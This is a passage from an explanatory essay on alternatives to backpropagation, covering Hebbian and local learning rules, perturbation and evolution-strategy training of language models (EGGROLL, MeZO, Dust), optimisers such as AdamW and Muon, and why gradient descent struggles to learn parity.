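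Some Hebbian results look better than this. One matches backpropagation, though probably mainly because the backpropagation baseline was weak. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined competition with the BCM rule and reached 75.2 percent on CIFAR-10, the same as backpropagation in the same network. Both had only 20 passes through the data, and Hua and colleagues got 87.0 percent from backpropagation in a network with a similar three-layer design.

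Hua and colleagues proposed a method called Global-guided Hebbian Learning, which comes much closer to backpropagation on ImageNet:

| Network | SoftHebb | Global-guided | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | 26.1% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-18, a residual network | Not reported | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50, a deeper one | Not reported | 73.1% | 76.0% |

The method sets the size of each weight change with a Hebbian formula like SoftHebb's, but takes the sign from the gradient, which the program computes with ordinary backpropagation. It therefore needs the same backward pass and stored activations as backpropagation, plus the Hebbian term, so it saves nothing on an ordinary computer. The researchers present the sign as a stand-in for chemicals such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction of change at a synapse. But dopamine spreads widely through the brain,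 while this method needs a separate sign for every weight.

The published formula is

Δw = η × sign(∂L/∂w) × |u(x − yw)|

where L is the loss. Gradient descent requires a minus sign in front. Its absence is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, because a network that really climbed the loss would not reach 73 percent on ImageNet.

To find out what the Hebbian part contributes, Hua and colleagues replaced it with its sign, so that every weight changed by the same amount. The accuracy of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7 to 63.2 percent, so the size of each change matters. One likely reason is that the Hebbian term, like the true gradient, tends to be small when the sending unit is inactive. But the comparison left out momentum and other techniques people normally use to make sign-based training work, so it doesn't show that Hebbian sizes are better than a well-tuned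 alternative.

The researchers also used the method to train a residual network with 1,202 layers, which is impressive as a test of stability. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0 percent, barely higher than the 86.7 percent reached with 20 layers. They give no backpropagation results for those depths, so it is hard to tell whether the extra layers learned anything useful.

### Accuracy and the gradient

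Several of these methods have results on full ImageNet alongside backpropagation in the same network. The table lists them by how far they fall short, in percentage points:

| Method | What earlier layers receive | Accuracy | Shortfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | Nothing | 26.1% | 32.8 | Hua and colleagues |
| Direct feedback alignment, three modules | Output error through random weights | 44.2% | 25.0 | Lin and colleagues |
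| Learned feedback, three modules | Output error through a model of the later layers | 61.3% | 7.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| Global-guided, ResNet-50 | The exact sign of each derivative | 73.1% | 2.9 | Hua and colleagues |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | Nearly the exact gradient | 66.2% | 1.5 | Kerjan and colleagues |

The shortfall shrinks as the signal more closely matches the gradient. The networks differ from row to row, so the exact figures aren't comparable. In SoftHebb's own network, the global-guided method fell short by 5.1 points, not 2.9. But in experiments that varied only the reach of the gradient, accuracy still rose with block size, both in the networks of Jiang and colleagues and in the 12-layer network that Wu and colleagues divided into blocks.

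The accuracy of the information matters more than the amount. Target propagation sends a separate number to every hidden unit, as backpropagation does, yet networks trained with it were right less than 2 percent of the time in the 2018 test. The global-guided method uses only one bit per weight from the gradient and does far better, because the bit is correct. This fits Baldi and Sadowski's estimate that the signs of the gradient alone provide most of the benefit of a small gradient step.

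Local rules trail backpropagation less on easier tasks. On CIFAR-100, the forward-forward network of Jiang and colleagues scored 70.8 percent, slightly above their backpropagation baseline of 70.2 percent. Because the shortfall often appears only on harder tasks, small benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a method could replace backpropagation.

### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of these methods can reply that researchers have spent decades choosing network designs, starting weights and step sizes that work well with backpropagation, while far fewer people have tuned the alternatives. Forward-forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59 to 91.8 percent in less than four years, which shows how much early results can understate a method. Kerjan and colleagues found that changing the starting size of the output weights affected results on the shrunken ImageNet photographs much more than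 switching between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation did.

Methods that closely approximate the gradient have an advantage in these comparisons because they can reuse backpropagation's settings. Kerjan and colleagues first tuned the settings that their method shares with backpropagation, and then only the few that control the nudging. A rule that moves the weights in quite different directions may need its own network designs and starting weights, and researchers have not spent decades looking for those as they have for backpropagation.

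Still, tuning probably doesn't explain most of the gap between local rules and backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues chose networks to suit target propagation, yet it did worse on ImageNet than feedback alignment, for which they made no such choice. Much of the later progress came from restoring information about the gradient, and letting that information cross a few more layers raised accuracy without decades of new tuning.

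The other reply is that GPUs suit backpropagation, because they can run the backward pass quickly and read any weight from memory. Prada and colleagues point out that this efficiency disappears when the computation is spread over physically separate units that can communicate only with their neighbours. But hardware can't explain the lower accuracy of local rules, since a GPU that simulates a local rule gets the same weights as a chip built for it would, apart from noise and rounding. Hardware affects the resources learning requires and how many experiments researchers can run.

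The evidence that local rules save time and memory is mixed. Lin and colleagues estimate that the backward computation for their residual network would take 0.24 milliseconds with random feedback and 0.78 with learned feedback, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation. These estimates assume that every part of the network has its own processor, so they count only the slowest part, and they leave out the forward pass. Jiang and colleagues cut peak memory from 16.8 to 10.2 GB at about the same speed, although some of the saving came from a smaller final classifier. When Chen had backpropagation process each batch in smaller pieces, a standard way to save memory, it used 4.2 GB, compared with 7.9 GB for forward-forward, and was also faster.

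Larger savings would have to come from hardware that does the learning physically. Scattered light can perform the random multiplications in direct feedback alignment, and Lin and colleagues cite work in which this was much faster and used less energy than backpropagation on conventional chips. Researchers have also run equilibrium propagation on networks of resistors and other physical systems, but only at very small scales. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the predictive coding network that did well on ImageNet could run efficiently on such hardware.

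## Can random trial and error replace the backward pass?

The local rules that come closest to backpropagation still need to send an error back through the network. Perturbation methods avoid this by making a small random change, running the network forward again, and measuring whether the loss rose or fell. Minsky's jitters machine changed one variable at a time, but modern versions change millions at once. Since late 2025, researchers have used perturbation methods to train small language models from scratch. Some of these models did better than ones trained with backpropagation on the same data, but perturbation used far more computation.

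### Weight perturbation

The simplest version works on the weights:

1. Draw a random number vₖ for each weight, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add σvₖ to each weight, where σ is small, and run a forward pass to get the new loss.
3. Divide the change in the loss by σ, then multiply by each weight's own random number. This gives an estimate of that weight's derivative.

In the earlier two-weight chain, the true derivatives were 1.454 and 0.427. If the random numbers are 1 and 1, the loss rises by about 1.881σ, so the method estimates both derivatives as 1.881. If they are 1 and −1, the loss rises by about 1.027σ and the estimates are 1.027 and −1.027, so the second one has the wrong sign. Averaging the estimates from these two trials gives the true derivatives.

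To see what happens in a larger network, write gₖ for the derivative of weight k. The loss changes by about σ(g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …), so the estimate for weight j is

gⱼvⱼ² + vⱼ × (the sum of gₖvₖ over all the other weights)

The first part averages gⱼ. The second part averages zero, but in any single trial it is noise, and every other weight adds to it. With W weights, the squared length of the noise is about W times that of the gradient. Averaging N trials divides this by N, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

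√(N/(N + W))

The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is why weight perturbation did so badly in Baldi and Sadowski's theoretical comparison.

### Node perturbation

Node perturbation adds the random numbers to the units' weighted sums instead. The change in the loss then gives an estimate of each unit's error, Bᵢ. Multiplying this estimate by the sending unit's activity gives the weight changes, just as in backpropagation. The sending unit's activity is already available, so discovering its effect by trial and error would be wasteful.

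A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs has a million weights but only 1,000 errors to estimate. With 1,000 trials on one example, the formula gives a cosine of 0.03 for weight perturbation and 0.71 for node perturbation. Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung compared the two methods for a single linear layer in 2003. They found that node perturbation learns more slowly than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of output units, and that weight perturbation is slower again by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

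Node perturbation can lose this advantage when the same weights are used for many examples. A single change to the weights can be tried on a whole batch, but each unit has a different error for every example. A transformer applies the same layer to every token, so for a text of 2,048 tokens, this layer would have about two million errors to estimate, which is more than its number of weights. Node perturbation is still efficient if each token's own loss is enough to tell whether the noise at that token helped.

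### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, are usually a form of weight perturbation with many trials per step. They create a population of copies of the network, add different noise to the weights of each one, score the copies, and move the weights toward those that did well:

Δw = α × the average of (score × noise) over the population

where α sets the step size.

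These methods work even if the network contains steps that block the gradient. The earlier threshold unit had a weighted sum of −0.2, and a small change had no effect. If noise in the weights gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.2, the unit switches on in 15.9 percent of the copies. Raising the average sum to −0.19 increases this to 17.1 percent. The average loss over the population therefore has a slope, even though each copy's loss changes only in jumps.

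If σ is small, this slope is close to the ordinary gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update approaches the gradient as networks grow, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√W. With larger noise, the average update can differ from the gradient. For example, if the loss is w³, the gradient is 3w², but the evolution strategy's update averages 3w² + 3σ². In large networks with little noise, an evolution strategy is mainly a noisier way to estimate what backpropagation computes.

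### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies are inefficient on GPUs because every copy has its own weights. The GPU has to fetch or generate a separate set for each copy, and may use each weight only once. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, solves this by giving the noise a simple structure. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000, it draws 1,000 numbers aᵢ and 1,000 numbers bⱼ, and uses aᵢbⱼ as the noise on the weight from unit j to unit i. The weighted sum is then

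Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + σaᵢbⱼ)Oⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼOⱼ + σaᵢ Σⱼ bⱼOⱼ

The first term uses the same weights for every copy, so the GPU can process the whole population together. The second adds only about 2,000 multiplications per copy to the original million.

This trick made training about 100 times faster for models with a billion weights and large populations, reaching up to 91 percent of the GPU's speed when it only generates output. Although each copy's noise has a very restricted pattern, the average over many copies does not. The trick reduces the compute each trial needs but not the number of trials, because the method still has to estimate an effect for every weight.

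Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model from scratch. Its weights are 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that fall outside the 8-bit range. Rounding to integers makes the network's output change in steps, so ordinary gradient descent can't train it directly. With a population of 1,048,576, the network reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, equivalent to guessing among about 10.6 equally likely characters. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with backpropagation, reached 3.58, or about 12 characters.

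Both models received the same amount of data, 16 sequences of text per step, but the integer model needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse than the larger populations.

The baseline was also fairly weak. The transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual choice for transformers, which tends to work much better. The two networks had different designs, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results came from the learning method. It does show that an evolution strategy can train a language model that backpropagation can't handle directly.

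### Fine-tuning with two forward passes

Evolution strategies look more practical for fine-tuning, where a model already trained on a large amount of text is adapted to a particular task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which adds random noise to the weights for one forward pass and subtracts the same noise for another. The difference between the two losses gives an estimate of the slope in that random direction. The program can regenerate the noise from a random seed instead of storing it, so fine-tuning takes no more memory than running the model.

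In a model with a billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00003 with the gradient, so theorists expected such methods to be catastrophically slow. One likely reason MeZO works anyway is that a pretrained model needs to change in relatively few ways to do a new task. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025) reports that during pretraining, by contrast, each layer's gradients are spread across many directions. This is consistent with EGGROLL's failure with a population of two.

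In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

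Reinforcement learning is the usual method for such tasks, and its advantage over random search is smaller than backpropagation's is in pretraining. The reward depends on the complete answer, so it has no derivative with respect to the weights. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. It therefore also relies on trial and error, but varies the answers instead of the weights.

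Qiu and colleagues found that their evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models they tried. Four months later, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with the same evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. The results for one model that both groups tested, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, were:

| Accuracy on Countdown | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
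|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |

In the later study, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four tasks, usually by three or four percentage points. Both methods did much better on Countdown than in the earlier study, so the settings or the scoring must have differed. Still, poor tuning of GRPO probably explains much of the original gap. The two methods took a similar number of steps on every task except Countdown, so the later study compares them at roughly the same compute.

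Sarkar and colleagues report a more favourable result. With equal hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35 percent on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight recurrent model, compared with 23 percent for GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a GPU, while GRPO could generate only 64. On transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged what the model already knew. Accuracy on Countdown almost stopped improving after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 95 percent of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most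 of them.

The earlier formula suggests why. With 30 trials and 1.5 billion weights, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.00014, so almost all of each step is random drift. If this drift hardly changes the reward, it does little harm to the new task and nothing in the training corrects it. But the model's older abilities may depend on the same weights. A larger population would reduce the drift but require more computation. The study tracked only one old ability in one model, so the typical amount of forgetting is uncertain.

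### Dust

In October 2026 the research lab Q Labs applied node perturbation to pretraining transformers. *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the first to compete with backpropagation at this task without using derivatives. Dust adds separate noise to a layer's outputs at every token, so one forward pass over thousands of tokens performs thousands of trials.

If the loss at a token falls, Dust gives credit to the noise at that token. Later tokens can use information from earlier ones, so Dust also gives credit for improvements in later predictions, with a factor that controls how much they count. It multiplies the noise by the credit and averages over many draws to estimate each unit's error at each token. It then multiplies these estimates by the layer's input to get the weight changes.

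Adding noise in several places at once would make it hard to tell which change had helped. 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, explains that Dust therefore perturbs different types of layer separately and reuses stored results where it can. For the layers inside attention, it measures how the noise changes attention's output, rather than using the change in the loss directly. It then combines this measurement with its existing estimate of that output's error. This resembles a single step of backpropagation, but with measurements instead of derivatives.

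Q Labs tested Dust on models with 2 million to 243 million weights, using up to 20 million tokens of web text. Larger populations gave better results, and the 243-million-weight model beat the smallest one at most population sizes. Dust perturbs units rather than weights and gets a separate loss from every token, so its noise need not grow with the number of weights. Its estimates also aligned more closely with backpropagation's gradient as the population grew, including in tests with up to a billion tokens.

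Dahal and colleagues found that, with plain stochastic gradient descent and the same data, Dust matched backpropagation at large populations and beat it in several settings. But 机器之心 notes that some of these wins come from fitted curves, not completed training runs. With AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, Dust did clearly worse than backpropagation.

Backpropagation gets much better results for the same compute. Dust approaches backpropagation's results only with large populations, and if each of 64 draws took one full forward pass, it would need about 21 times as much arithmetic. In one test, a 37.7-million-weight model was trained on 10 million tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, backpropagation needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern GPU can perform in well under a minute. Dust with AdamW took 1.76 hours and ended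 with a higher loss than backpropagation.

Q Labs also estimates that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer version of EGGROLL, but this figure is an extrapolation. In the actual experiments, Dust with 64 draws per token did better than EGGROLL with a population of 16,384, a 256-fold difference.

### Giving backpropagation more compute

According to 机器之心, an outside group, SOTAAZ Lab, roughly reproduced Dust's results for one pass through the data with plain stochastic gradient descent, but found only a small difference between Dust and backpropagation. Backpropagation performed clearly better with a better optimiser or several passes through the same data, and it still used far less compute.

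A serious objection to the claim that Dust turns extra compute into better learning is that Dust runs many forward passes on each token, while the baseline gets one forward and one backward pass. If data is scarce and compute is plentiful, the natural comparison is with the best use of backpropagation under the same conditions. Q Labs' earlier project, q0, trained several models on the same data, combined their predictions, and reported about 12.9 times the data efficiency of a reference method.

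Dahal and colleagues argue that search may overtake backpropagation as compute grows, much as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, overtook a version that had started from human games. But AlphaGo Zero still trained its network with backpropagation. And if a larger population mainly brings Dust's estimate closer to the gradient, the extra compute goes towards approximating something that backpropagation provides for about the compute of three forward passes. To do better with the same optimiser, Dust would have to benefit from the remaining difference between its estimate and the gradient, perhaps because noise smooths the loss. That is possible, but the small margin in the reproduction is weak evidence for it.

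### The Noise speedrun

Q Labs then started *Noise* (2026), a public competition to improve on Dust. Entrants must train a model with 37.7 million weights in one pass through 10 million tokens, without any backward pass. One track rewards the lowest loss, with no time limit, and the other rewards the shortest time to a loss of 4.2.

In ten days, the time to reach 4.2 fell from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. The best results on the other track, which compares methods on the same data, were:

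| Method | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dust with AdamW | 4.167 | 65 |
| Backpropagation with Adam | 3.769 | 43 |
| Noise record | 3.676 | 39 |

The record used a different optimiser from the backpropagation baseline, and Q Labs says backpropagation is still ahead when it uses the same optimiser. The time record doesn't compare the methods at equal compute either, because some of the improvement came from spreading the work over several GPUs and from faster code.

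The largest advance on both tracks came from making the perturbations less random. One entry replaced Dust's random draws with a complete set of patterns of 1 and −1, all at right angles to one another. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) form such a set, and together they gave the exact derivatives. The same approach can measure every unit's effect without the noise caused by overlapping random patterns.

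That entry held attention fixed during the measurements, which lost some of the information about how one token affects another. Later entries recovered part of that information with more measurements. They also improved by measuring the error once, at the top of the network, and passing it down to every block. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the error at the top is a rough guide to the error at every earlier block. The records therefore depend partly on sending an error to earlier layers, even though the rules ban a backward pass.

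Q Labs warns that most of the records are tuned to this one setting and that larger scales will require more fundamental changes. It planned to triple the training data to 30 million tokens, which is still tiny compared with the 15 trillion used to train Apertus.

### Where perturbation methods are useful

Perturbation methods are most useful when a gradient is unavailable, for instance because a model calls an external program or uses integer arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues converted a language model with 7 billion weights to 8-bit integers, then used EGGROLL to restore some of the mathematical ability it had lost. A gradient can also be unavailable in physical hardware. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) study weight and node perturbation as ways to estimate the gradient in the device itself. A chip trained this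 way needs to measure its loss but doesn't need connections that carry errors backward.

These methods are a good choice when the model would not otherwise fit in memory. EGGROLL fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on 32 GPUs in 12 hours, in a setup where GRPO was infeasible because Adam needs extra memory. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 30 percent. The GPUs also exchange little data, because each one only has to share the scores of its copies. The others can recreate the noise from its random seeds, whereas backpropagation on several GPUs usually requires them to exchange entire gradients.

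Random search is probably most promising for large language models on tasks that give a single reward after a long answer. Backpropagation can't differentiate the reward in these tasks, so random search is at less of a disadvantage. Its best results come close to those of reinforcement learning and sometimes beat them for the same compute. No perturbation method has yet done this against well-tuned backpropagation in pretraining.

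## In what senses is gradient descent wasteful?

In an interview published in 1991, Marvin Minsky said that backpropagation "takes typically 100,000 repetitions" and "cannot learn anything difficult". The second complaint was wrong, since networks trained with gradient descent now write software and have produced important new results in mathematics. Minsky and Papert had warned in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* that methods of this kind solve easy problems but almost always become impractical on larger ones. However, bigger networks trained on more data have usually done better.

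The complaint about repetitions still applies. If each step averaged the gradient over four million tokens, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would take nearly four million steps. But Minsky accepted that the standard had changed. He said that in the 1960s an efficient method was one that needed a few thousand trials, but that with newer computers a million was "not so bad".

Backpropagation computes each gradient with little arithmetic, so the more serious waste is probably in how many gradients training needs and which examples they come from. Training might take more steps than a better method would, need more examples than the task requires, or use as much computation on examples that teach the network nothing as on those that teach it a lot.

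### Narrow valleys

The earlier loss ½(100a² + b²) shows why gradient descent can take so many steps. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 for the weight a and 1 for the weight b. The loss is therefore shaped like a long, narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along the bottom.

Gradient descent uses the same learning rate for both weights, although the loss is steeper in a than in b. The derivative with respect to a is 100a, so at a learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes a by −a and takes it to zero. The derivative with respect to b is just b, so each step shrinks b by only 1 percent, and reducing it a thousandfold takes about 690 steps. The learning rate can't be doubled, because it has to stay below 0.02 for a to converge.

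The number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number. If the curvatures were 1 and 10,000, the same calculation would give about 69,000 steps.

Newton's method divides each derivative by the curvature. The steps are then 100a/100 = a and b/1 = b, so both weights reach zero in one step from any starting point. The method is called second-order because it uses second derivatives, which measure curvature. If the valley runs diagonally, it needs the full table of second derivatives, including those that describe how changing one weight alters the slope for another.

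Newton's method is impractical for a large network, which has too many second derivatives to store. With a billion weights, they would take up about a million terabytes, even at two bytes each and with duplicates left out. Solving the equations for a single Newton step in the standard way would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50 times as many as the entire training run of Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights.

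Even with unlimited computing power, Newton's method would have other problems. The curvature of a network's loss changes along the way, so one step is never enough. In some directions the loss curves downward, like the top of a hill. The curvature is then negative, and dividing by it reverses the step, so plain Newton's method climbs toward the top. The second derivatives also have to come from a sample of the training data, which makes them noisy.

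### Cheaper corrections

Momentum is the simplest remedy. It adds part of the previous step to each new one, so small steps along the valley floor build up while steps across the valley partly cancel. With the best settings, it shrinks both weights in the example a thousandfold in under 60 steps. It stores only one extra number per weight.

AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most language models, also gives each weight its own step size. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) sets out its two running averages. If g is a weight's latest derivative, they are

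m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₁ and β₂ are numbers just below 1 that control how slowly the averages change. Leaving out a correction that matters early in training, the weight w then changes by

Δw = −η m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is the momentum, and dividing by √v makes the step smaller for weights whose derivatives have been large. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and the last term shrinks every weight slightly. In the example, a has much larger derivatives than b at first, so AdamW gives it a smaller learning rate.

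This works less well when the valley is diagonal. Suppose the curvature is 100 in the direction where two weights rise together, and 1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. The curvature for each weight on its own is 50.5, so AdamW scales both step sizes by about the same factor, which leaves the valley just as narrow.

### Muon

Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of the gradient. A matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and Muon changes the averaged gradient, also a matrix, to make these amounts equal. Directions with weak gradients then get steps as large as those with strong ones.

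For example, suppose the averaged gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Output 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 10 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 1. Muon sets both factors to 1, which gives a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. On its first step, when its averages contain only one gradient, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, so every entry becomes 1. The resulting step is entirely in the direction (1, 1) and has no component in the direction (1, −1).

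*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Muon then rescales the step to about the size that AdamW would take. People use Muon for the matrices inside the network and AdamW for the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The guide repeats a claim that Muon needs half as many steps as AdamW to reach the same loss. It also lists several Chinese models trained with Muon or a variant, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.

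### How much do better steps save?

The claim that Muon halves the number of steps probably depends on comparing it with a poorly tuned AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps, on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing just one of these settings, the learning rate, could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimiser that is no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear twice as fast.

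So they tuned each optimiser separately and counted how many tokens each needed to reach a given loss at the end of training. Waiting until the end matters because researchers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the rate falls.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon, all multiplied the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately. Their speedup fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion, so the share of tokens they saved fell from about 29 percent to 9 percent.

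Another comparison from 2025, by Semenov and others, ranked AdEMAMix and Mars, two methods that reduce noise by averaging gradients, above Muon. Wen and colleagues think their own results differ largely because that study's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while theirs used at least 400,000. Averaging helps more when there are fewer tokens per step because the gradient is noisier, while the shape of the landscape matters more when there are more tokens, which suits Muon.

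The advantage may not really shrink with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 times for matrix-based methods on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, provided the learning rate and other settings were adjusted correctly as the models grew. With incorrect scaling, the gains quickly vanished. The shrinking advantage that Wen and colleagues found could therefore be partly a tuning problem, although they also tuned very carefully. Both studies stopped at models far smaller than Apertus.

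Taking fewer steps doesn't always save time, because Muon does extra arithmetic at each step. Wen and colleagues cite work that keeps this overhead below 10 percent. But in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tested small language and image models, the optimiser took up over half the training time with standard Muon. Given equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons. Given equal training time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language.

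These gains of 10 to 40 percent are much smaller than the 690-fold saving in the two-weight example, partly because they are measured against AdamW, which already removes some of the problem. Muon also only approximates Newton's method, and considers one matrix at a time. A lot of waste may therefore remain, but the experiments show that nobody has found a computationally practical way to remove much more of it by taking better steps.

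### Parity

The clearest case of gradient descent needing too many examples is parity. Each input is a list of n random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of size k are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't given the positions of those k bits. XOR is the case where k and n are both 2.

Each example gives an equation about the hidden rule. Suppose there are three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits that matter and 0 for the rest. Arithmetic here keeps only whether a number is odd or even, so 1 + 1 = 0. Three examples might be

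- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label depends on the first and last bits. This method, called Gaussian elimination, needs only about n examples, whatever k is. With 100 bits it takes around a million simple operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

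This problem is much harder for gradient descent, because the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the derivative for a weight is proportional to −(label − output) × g, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the product of the label and g depends on the hidden rule, and its average over many examples measures how strongly the label is correlated with g.

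Any two different parity rules are completely uncorrelated on random inputs. They are like directions at right angles, so if g has a typical size of 1, its squared correlations with all the possible rules add up to at most 1. With 100 bits and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible rules. The typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/402. Detecting a correlation that small above the random variation between examples takes about 402², or 161,700, examples. The number of examples needed is roughly the number of possible rules:

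| Bits that matter, out of 100 | Possible rules | Examples to detect a typical signal in the gradient | Examples for elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | About 5,000 | About 100 |
| 3 | 161,700 | About 160,000 | About 100 |
| 5 | 75 million | About 75 million | About 100 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | About 17 trillion | About 100 |

The last row requires more examples than Apertus's training data had tokens. For a fixed k, the number of rules grows roughly as n^k.

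Boaz Barak and colleagues tested this in 2022 with several kinds of ordinary network, including transformers. The networks learned parity in a number of steps that grew like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical limit for methods that rely on averages over the data. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. While it was flat, the gradient was slowly strengthening the weights from the right bits, so the networks weren't finding the answer by random guessing.

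### Is parity a fair test?

Elimination works because whoever uses it already knows that the rule is a parity, an assumption gradient descent doesn't make. In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the parity of four bits, which took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible inputs, or 45,200 in total. Minsky and Papert asked whether that result was good or bad. Elimination could have found the rule from four well-chosen examples, but a learner that started with no knowledge of the rule would have needed all 16, because any input could have had either label. The lack of an assumption therefore explains the difference between four examples and 16, but not why the network needed thousands of presentations of each.

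Elimination is also fragile, because a few wrong equations usually ruin the answer. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about 1 in 40,000. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that learning parity from noisy labels is hard for every method. Real data nearly always contain some noise, and few real tasks depend on a combination of bits where every smaller combination is useless for predicting the label.

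In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parity. They chose the connections and starting weights specially so that the network works like a computer running a learning program. Each gradient step writes information about an example into the weights, and the rest of the network processes this stored information. Such a network could in effect learn parity by Gaussian elimination.

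This is consistent with the calculation above, which applies to gradients averaged over many examples. The gradient from a single example can contain a lot of information about that example, and averaging removes most of it. Abbe and Sandon showed that their result fails when each step averages over enough examples. Large language models average over millions of tokens per step, and nobody builds an elimination program into their starting weights. So the theorem shows that gradient descent can learn parity efficiently in some setups, but we can infer little from it about how efficiently ordinary networks learn.

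Gradient descent would be a terrible way to teach a language model one particular parity rule, but it has taught models about elimination, which is a better method for finding any such rule. A model can write an elimination program and run it.

### Hard for every method

On parity, a different method does far better than gradient descent, but a 2021 theorem concerns problems where there may be no better method. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani studied the problem that gradient descent solves, which is finding a point where no small step makes much progress. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* explains their result.

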